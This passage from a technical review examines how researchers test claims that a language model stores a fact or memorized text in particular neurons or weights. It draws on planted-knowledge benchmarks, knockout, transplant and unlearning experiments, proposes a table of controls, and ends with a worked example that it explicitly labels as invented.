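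On either interpretation, a localization method that is given only one kind of question will probably miss parts that matter for another. Planted tests could easily hide this failure. LACUNA confines a person's details to one mask for both running text and questions, so the answer key is the same however the experimenter asks. Knockouts with a single question format have a related weakness. In Gemma 2 9B, removing the parts for a pairing lowered accuracy on the locations of landmarks by 20 to 72 percent when the model answered directly, but by only 12 to 30 percent when it reasoned in writing first. The model seems to have reached some of the facts through parts it uses for other tasks.

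### Memorized paragraphs across layers and attention

All five INJ methods rank only feed-forward neurons, but *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues, 2024) examined every kind of component in GPT-Neo 125M, a small open model. The study compared 442 paragraphs that the model could continue exactly for 50 tokens with 12,422 that it could not. Memorization involved many layers and components, but the gradients for memorized paragraphs were more concentrated in the lower layers than those for the other paragraphs.

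One attention head, in layer 1, stood out. It attends mostly to the rarest words in a paragraph, and its attention to tokens has a correlation of −0.97 with their frequency rank. Stoehr and colleagues suggest that the model might use a paragraph's rare words as a signature for looking it up. If so, the head would be part of the lookup, and the text itself could be stored elsewhere. Either way, a method that scores only feed-forward neurons cannot find this head, even if its INJ score is perfect.

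To check their localization, Stoehr and colleagues trained the model to forget memorized paragraphs while keeping its other continuations unchanged. They updated only the 0.1 percent of weights with the largest gradients for this objective. After ten steps, the model had forgotten more, with less damage, than when they updated every weight. Updating a random 0.1 percent of the weights achieved almost nothing.

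This seems to contradict Lee and colleagues, who found that random neurons worked as well as the planted ones, but the two experiments differ in an important way. A weight's gradient measures how quickly the objective improves when that weight moves, so the weights with the largest gradients are bound to have an advantage over ten steps. Lee and colleagues changed 10 percent of the output vectors, a hundred times the share changed in GPT-Neo, which leaves far more ways to compensate. The short run in GPT-Neo shows which weights produce forgetting fastest, and these need not be the weights that store the paragraphs.

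DEL provides separate evidence that memorized text is spread across layers. Chang and colleagues switched off about 300 neurons in GPT-2 XL, choosing either the top few in every layer or the top 300 in a single layer. Choosing from every layer erased the target text much more effectively. Even switching off 1,500 neurons in one layer erased less, except in the lowest layers, where it also damaged everything else. If the text were stored in one layer, switching off neurons in that layer should have worked better.

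For a method tested on INJ, this is mostly good news, because INJ also spreads its planted vectors over all the layers.

### How far planted results might carry over

The best case for transfer is that INJ uses natural sentences, ordinary next-token training and storage across many layers, and that the methods that find its planted neurons also find neurons that matter for natural recitation. These methods can be useful even if the neurons they find also affect other memorized text, as long as they affect the target more. In the largest Pythia model, removing the top 0.1 percent of neurons ranked by Hard Concrete did nearly eight times as much damage to the target as to other memorized text.

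There is also evidence that recall of some naturally learned knowledge depends heavily on a single neuron. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) looked for the neuron in Qwen2.5-7B that responded most strongly and consistently to the name of each of 200 well-known people, places and other entities. Nearly all of these neurons were in the lowest six layers. The researchers then multiplied each neuron's activation by a negative number. Doing this to Barack Obama's neuron lowered a score for recalling facts about him from 1.0 to 0.12, while the score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 had a selective effect of this kind.

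They also ran the test in the other direction, replacing the name in a question with "X", giving the model an average internal state for that position, and switching on the matching neuron. The right answer was among the model's top five next tokens for 63.3 percent of the 109 questions it could answer with the name present, compared with 1.8 percent when they switched on another entity's neuron. The same neuron usually responded to misspellings and abbreviations of the name, and to the name in other languages.

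These results are limited evidence for transfer. Yona and colleagues tuned the strength of the activation for each entity, and the effects were weaker in the other six models they tried. Reversing a neuron also does more than switching it off, because it sends the rest of the network a signal it would not normally receive. And one neuron can hardly contain all of the model's knowledge about Obama, so it probably identifies the subject of the question for later layers, which supply the facts. That would fit with Elhelo and colleagues' results if a model identifies the subject in one place and then retrieves or reports the fact through parts that depend on the task.

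So a good INJ score is a reason to expect that a method will find parts an ordinary model relies on for a text. But a method with 82 percent recall on the planted neurons won't necessarily find 82 percent of a natural memory, which may share its neurons with related texts, use attention, and change with the question. A method with a poor score may still be worth using. Integrated Gradients missed most of the planted neurons in the larger models, but on naturally memorized text it was often the most specific of the five methods.

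## What a claim that a fact has been localized should show

We know of no agreed standard for claiming that a model stores a fact in a particular place. The nearest proposals cover interpretability research in general. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) calls on researchers to develop shared guidelines, and suggests requiring a method to recover a known mechanism, where one exists, before anyone applies it to an ordinary model. *Position* (2026) audits ten interpretability papers for the assumptions behind their causal claims.

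The table lists eight tests drawn from the experiments on planted and natural knowledge. "Published" means researchers have used the test on facts or memorized text. "Inferred" means the test is based on reasoning from their results, but researchers haven't recommended it in print.

| What to measure | Control | False claim it catches | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of planted weights or neurons the method finds, in the unit the claim uses | Random ranking | "This method can find facts at this level of detail" | Published |
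| Loss of the fact when the located parts are off | A model that never learned the fact, and parts the method picks for another fact | "The model needs these parts for this fact" | Knockout published, controls inferred |
| Share of the fact that appears when only the located weights go into a model without it | All the other weights, transplanted in the same way | "The fact is stored here" | Inferred, adapted from circuit research |
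| Damage to closely related facts | Damage to unrelated facts | "These parts hold this fact", when they serve every capital city | Published |
| Overlap of the located parts, and effect of the knockout, across wordings and tasks | Overlap with the parts located for other facts | "This is the fact's location", when it belongs to one kind of question | Published, overlap control inferred |
| Overlap between repeated runs with new random seeds and prompts | Overlap expected by chance | "These exact neurons", when another run would name others | Inferred |
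| Every knockout, transplant or edit, repeated on other weights | An equal number of random weights, and of the largest weights | "These parts are special" | Random weights published, largest weights inferred |
| Return of the fact after further training on other facts | A model that never learned it, trained in the same way | "The fact is gone" | Test published, control inferred |

The researcher should state the claim in falsifiable form before running any of these tests. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) asks for a stable causal unit, predictable effects of an intervention, and clear criteria for success or failure. For a fact, this means naming the unit (single weights, neurons or layers), how many of them hold the fact, and which questions the model must answer correctly to count as knowing it. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues for setting numerical thresholds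 before the analysis, so that nobody can quietly replace a failed claim with a weaker one.

The unit matters because evidence for a coarse location doesn't support a fine one. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) studied models that fill in masked tokens over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. Causal tracing, a gradient-based attribution method and knockouts all identified the early-to-middle feed-forward layers at the last token of the subject's name. This is decent evidence that the models use those layers to recall facts, but it can't support a claim about 0.5 percent of the neurons in them. Even at the level of layers, the best ones to edit only partly overlapped with those that tracing identified.

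### Testing the method on a known mechanism

Researchers have also planted circuits in models. A circuit is the set of components and connections through which a model performs a task. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) built 86 small transformers whose circuits they chose in advance. They based 85 on short programs that a tool called Tracr can compile directly into a transformer's weights. The last completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary".

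Compiled transformers are unrealistic because most of their weights are zero, so Gupta and colleagues trained new ones to follow the same circuits. They ran a model on two inputs and replaced one component's activation on the first input with its activation on the second. If the component belonged to the circuit, they trained the model's output to change exactly as the program's output would. An earlier version of this training used only this step, and components outside the circuit still affected the answers, so Gupta and colleagues added a penalty for any change in the answer when they swapped an outside component's activation.

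LACUNA could use this penalty to discourage unplanted weights from doing part of the recall. The penalty would have to exempt the parts of the model that recognize a person's name and produce the answer, since the model can't answer without them.

Known circuits also made it easier to tell methods apart. Earlier researchers had compared two methods on circuits worked out by hand and found them about equally good. One, ACDC, removes connections and checks the effect on the output, while the other trains a mask over components. On 16 of the new models, ACDC was clearly better (p ≈ 0.0004).

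Gupta and colleagues regard their benchmark as a worst-case check, because a method that fails on such simple models is unlikely to work on large ones. But they also found very small gradients in their models, possibly because they had trained the models to perfect scores. Small gradients could handicap a gradient-based method for a reason that doesn't apply to ordinary models. So a failure on planted knowledge also needs an explanation before anyone discards the method.

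A test on planted facts has to match the claim, so INJ suits a claim about neurons and LACUNA suits a claim about single weights. The researcher should name as many neurons or weights in the test as in the claim, and report precision as well as recall.

### Switching the located parts off

The result of a knockout can depend on what replaces the missing activation. When Gupta and colleagues replaced activations with their average values, only components inside the known circuit affected the output. When they set activations to zero, some outside components appeared to matter too. This might mean that the circuits were not quite as clean as intended, but researchers distrust zeroing because it can put a network into a state it never normally reaches. DEL sets neurons to zero, so a claim that it has localized a fact would be stronger if the fact also disappeared when the neurons took their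 average values, or their values from a prompt about something else.

A random set of neurons is a necessary control but an easy one to beat. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which concerns claims about how models explain themselves, includes a harder control. Its experiments erase a direction in a model's activations that supposedly carries a particular cue. In one comparison, an erasure of similar size, using a direction obtained from shuffled labels, reproduced 61 to 76 percent of the cue's effect, so most of the effect didn't depend on having found the cue.

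For a fact, the equivalent control is to run the same localization method on a different fact with the same wording and switch off the neurons it returns. These neurons will tend to be active and influential, like the original ones, so they make a fairer comparison than random neurons. Switching off the largest weights is a useful second control because a method may select parts that contribute a lot to any text. "Largest" should mean the longest output vectors if the claim is about neurons, and the largest absolute values if it is about single weights.

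### Keeping or transplanting the located parts

A knockout can show that a model needs certain parts, but not that those parts are enough. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, test this by keeping only the circuit and replacing every other activation with its value on a different input. They measure how well the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour:

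$$f(C) = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the difference between the model's scores for two possible answers, $N$ is the full model, $C$ is the model with only the circuit intact, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component replaced. $f = 1$ means that the circuit gives the same difference as the full model. Mueller and colleagues calculate $f$ for ten circuit sizes, from 0.1 to 100 percent of the connections, and measure the area between the curve and 1. A smaller area is better, and using all ten sizes prevents researchers from reporting only the size at which their method does best.

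A circuit can do well on this measure without being the right one. Exact activation patching, which tests each connection separately, had an area of 0.02 on the task with Mary and John in GPT-2, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. No other method did better. But in a small model with a known circuit for the same task, its AUC for finding the right connections was 0.28, below the 0.44 of a random ranking. Mueller and colleagues point out that they ran the method, which is slow, on fewer examples, and that testing connections separately may not predict the effect of removing several. The result is fragile because it comes from only one model with a known circuit, and a random ranking should have scored about 0.5, but it is still a reason to require both tests.

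For a stored fact, keeping activations has another weakness. They may already contain an answer that the model retrieved somewhere else, as in the case of neurons that turn "Paris" into the right multiple-choice option. Transplanting weights avoids this problem. Suppose that $\theta_A$ are the weights of a model that knows the fact, and $\theta_B$ those of a matched model that had the same training without it. Let $S$ be the located weights, $m_S$ a mask that is 1 for them and 0 elsewhere, and $p$ the accuracy on questions about the fact. The transplanted share is

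$$T(S) = \frac{p\bigl(\theta_B + m_S \odot (\theta_A-\theta_B)\bigr)-p(\theta_B)}{p(\theta_A)-p(\theta_B)}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies weight by weight. The researcher should calculate $T$ for the located weights and again for all the others. If the first is near 1 and the second near 0, the located weights hold the fact and the rest don't. If both are near 1, the model has two usable copies. If both are near 0, the fact needs changes in both places, or the two models have drifted too far apart for the transplant to work.

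This formula adapts the one in MIB and has not been benchmarked. It also requires a matched model, so unless someone retrains the model without the fact, claims about facts from ordinary training must be limited to what knockouts can support.

### Finding where a fact enters the computation

A part of a model that has a large effect on an answer may only extract it from information that other parts supplied. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) compare choosing locations by their effect on the output, which they call output tracing, with choosing them by their role in recall. In their account, early feed-forward layers look up facts about an athlete and add them to the internal vector at the athlete's name. Later components extract the sport and turn it into an answer.

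To find the lookup layers in Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, they trained a probe (a simple classifier) after each layer to predict an athlete's sport from the model's internal vector. They chose the feed-forward layers where the probe's accuracy rose quickly, from layer 2 to layer 7 or 8. Then they trained only these layers to forget which athletes play basketball, while preserving the other athletes' sports and the model's performance on general text. They repeated this training on parts of each model chosen by other methods. The table gives accuracy in percent.

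| Weights trained | Basketball players, original question | Other athletes | Basketball players, multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup layers | 0.2 | 99.5 | 11.0 | 61.3 |
| Causal tracing | 20.1 | 99.8 | 84.9 | 61.1 |
| Attribution patching | 0.0 | 100 | 76.7 | 60.2 |
| Random components | 95.2 | 98.0 | 82.2 | 61.2 |
| All feed-forward layers | 0.0 | 99.4 | 27.9 | 60.6 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 98.5 | 19.6 | 59.5 |

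Attribution patching is a fast approximation of activation patching. After the parts it selected were trained, the model never answered the original question correctly, but it still chose the right sport in 76.7 percent of the multiple-choice questions. Anyone who tested only the original wording would have concluded that the fact was gone.

The lookup layers' advantage is less certain than the comparison with output tracing suggests. Training the whole model, without localization, lowered multiple-choice accuracy to 19.6 percent. If these questions offered four sports, as in Guo and colleagues' editing tests, guessing would give 25 percent. A score of 11 percent would then mean that the model had partly learned to avoid "basketball", which isn't the same as forgetting who plays it. The random components are also a weak control, because they were trained with settings tuned for causal tracing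 instead of settings tuned for them, and this training caused almost no forgetting even in the original format.

A second experiment gives better evidence for the lookup layers. Guo and colleagues picked 16 or 64 athletes and trained the models to give each one a different sport, so the models could not get the right answers just by avoiding a single word. On multiple-choice questions, models edited at the lookup layers gave the new sport more often than models edited anywhere else, by a margin of more than 40 percent.

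They then retrained the edited models on the true sports of half these athletes and tested the other half. Up to 63 percent of the old answers returned after edits chosen by causal tracing, compared with about 20 percent after edits to the lookup layers. But editing random components or the whole model was competitive with editing the lookup layers in this test. The result is good evidence that causal tracing is a poor guide to lasting edits, but much weaker evidence that a lasting edit requires finding the lookup layers.

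The lookup layers are also a very coarse location. For one set of facts, they contained 1.1 billion weights, and the same layers served every fact in the set. The experiment supports a claim about a stage of factual recall, but not about where the model stores any one athlete's sport.

### Related facts and repeated runs

The best test of specificity uses facts that share the target's relation, subject or wording. Boglioni and colleagues decided against using attribution methods as ground truth partly because the neurons these methods select are largely shared across memorized sequences. If a researcher claims to have localized the capital of Ireland, tests on other capitals and other facts about Ireland are much more likely to reveal such sharing than tests on unrelated trivia.

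The stability of a result depends on the method's randomness and its sensitivity to the prompt's wording. Hard Concrete draws random masks during training, so the researcher should run it several times. Activations and Zero-Out return the same list for the same prompt whatever the seed, so only rewording the prompt tests their stability. Two random lists that each contain 0.5 percent of the neurons will share about 0.5 percent of their members, so an overlap of 10 percent is far above chance but still too low to support a claim about exact neurons.

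A working method can still produce an unstable list. If two neurons can replace each other, one run may keep the first and the next run the second. Switching off the neurons from both runs together would show whether the fact depends on the pair. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition based on MIB, found that filtering out components with unstable contributions was particularly effective for finding circuits. This filtering helps produce a reliable core of components, but it could also discard both neurons in such a pair.

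### A worked example

Suppose a team reports that a language model stores the name of the mayor of Tarnwick in 0.5 percent of its feed-forward neurons, and that switching them off deletes the name. This example and all its numbers are invented. The model has 300,000 such neurons, so the claim covers 1,500. The team also has a matched model trained without the mayor's name. The original model completes sentences about the mayor correctly 96 percent of the time, and the matched model does so 4 percent of the time by producing common surnames.

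| Test | Result | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Planted facts, naming 0.5% of neurons | Finds 35% of the planted neurons | Random 0.5%, longest output vectors 6% |
| Knockout, accuracy on sentences | 96% → 21% | After switching off random neurons 95%, longest vectors 90%, neurons chosen for another mayor 70% |
| Same knockout, accuracy on other mayors | 95% → 71% | Unrelated facts 95% → 93% |
| Same knockout, multiple choice with four options | 94% → 79% | Matched model 25% |
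| Overlap of lists from new wordings | 60% | Lists for another mayor 35% |
| Overlap of lists from new seeds | 70% | Chance 0.5% |
| Transplant into the matched model | 4% → 31% | Random neurons 4%, all other weights 58% |
| Knockout followed by training on other mayors | 21% → 52% | Matched model after the same training 6% |

The planted facts in the first test each occupied 0.5 percent of the neurons, so recall equals precision. If the method does equally well on the real fact, about 525 of the 1,500 listed neurons are correct. The list is much better than chance or vector length could produce, but the team can't claim to have found the exact neurons.

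The knockout removes 75 of the 92 points that separate the two models, or about 82 percent of the knowledge by this measure. Knocking out neurons chosen for another mayor removes 26 points, so roughly a third of the effect may come from parts that help with mayors in general. The 24-point fall for other mayors is consistent with this. On multiple-choice questions, the model keeps 54 points of its 69-point lead over the matched model, so it can still retrieve the name in another way.

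The transplant is the hardest result for the team to explain away. Transplanting the 1,500 neurons into the matched model transfers 27 of the 92 points, or 29 percent, while transplanting all the other weights transfers 59 percent. More of what the model learned about the mayor can be recovered from the other weights than from these neurons. The knockout had a large effect because the model depends on these neurons to complete the sentence, even though much of the information is stored elsewhere.

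The team can then compare these results with five grades of claim, which are inferred from the tests and not taken from a published scale:

| Grade | Evidence it needs | Verdict on the report |
|---|---|---|
| Affects the output | The knockout does more damage than switching off random or large neurons | Passes |
| Needed for this fact | The damage is mostly specific to the fact, and the location is stable over seeds and wordings | Passes for completing sentences, with some damage to other mayors |
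| Holds part of the fact | The method recovers planted knowledge, and the transplant beats random weights | Passes for the list as a whole, but not for each neuron |
| Stored here | The transplant restores nearly all of the fact, in every task tested | Fails, at 29 percent |
| Stored here and nowhere else | The other weights restore almost nothing, and the fact does not resurface | Fails, at 59 percent restored and 52 percent accuracy after further training |

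The claim that the fact was deleted also fails, because the name comes back after training on other mayors and the matched model doesn't acquire it in the same way. The team could still report that these 1,500 neurons hold part of what the model learned about Tarnwick's mayor, and that the model relies on them heavily when it completes a sentence with the mayor's name. Without a matched model, the team couldn't report that the neurons hold part of what the model learned.
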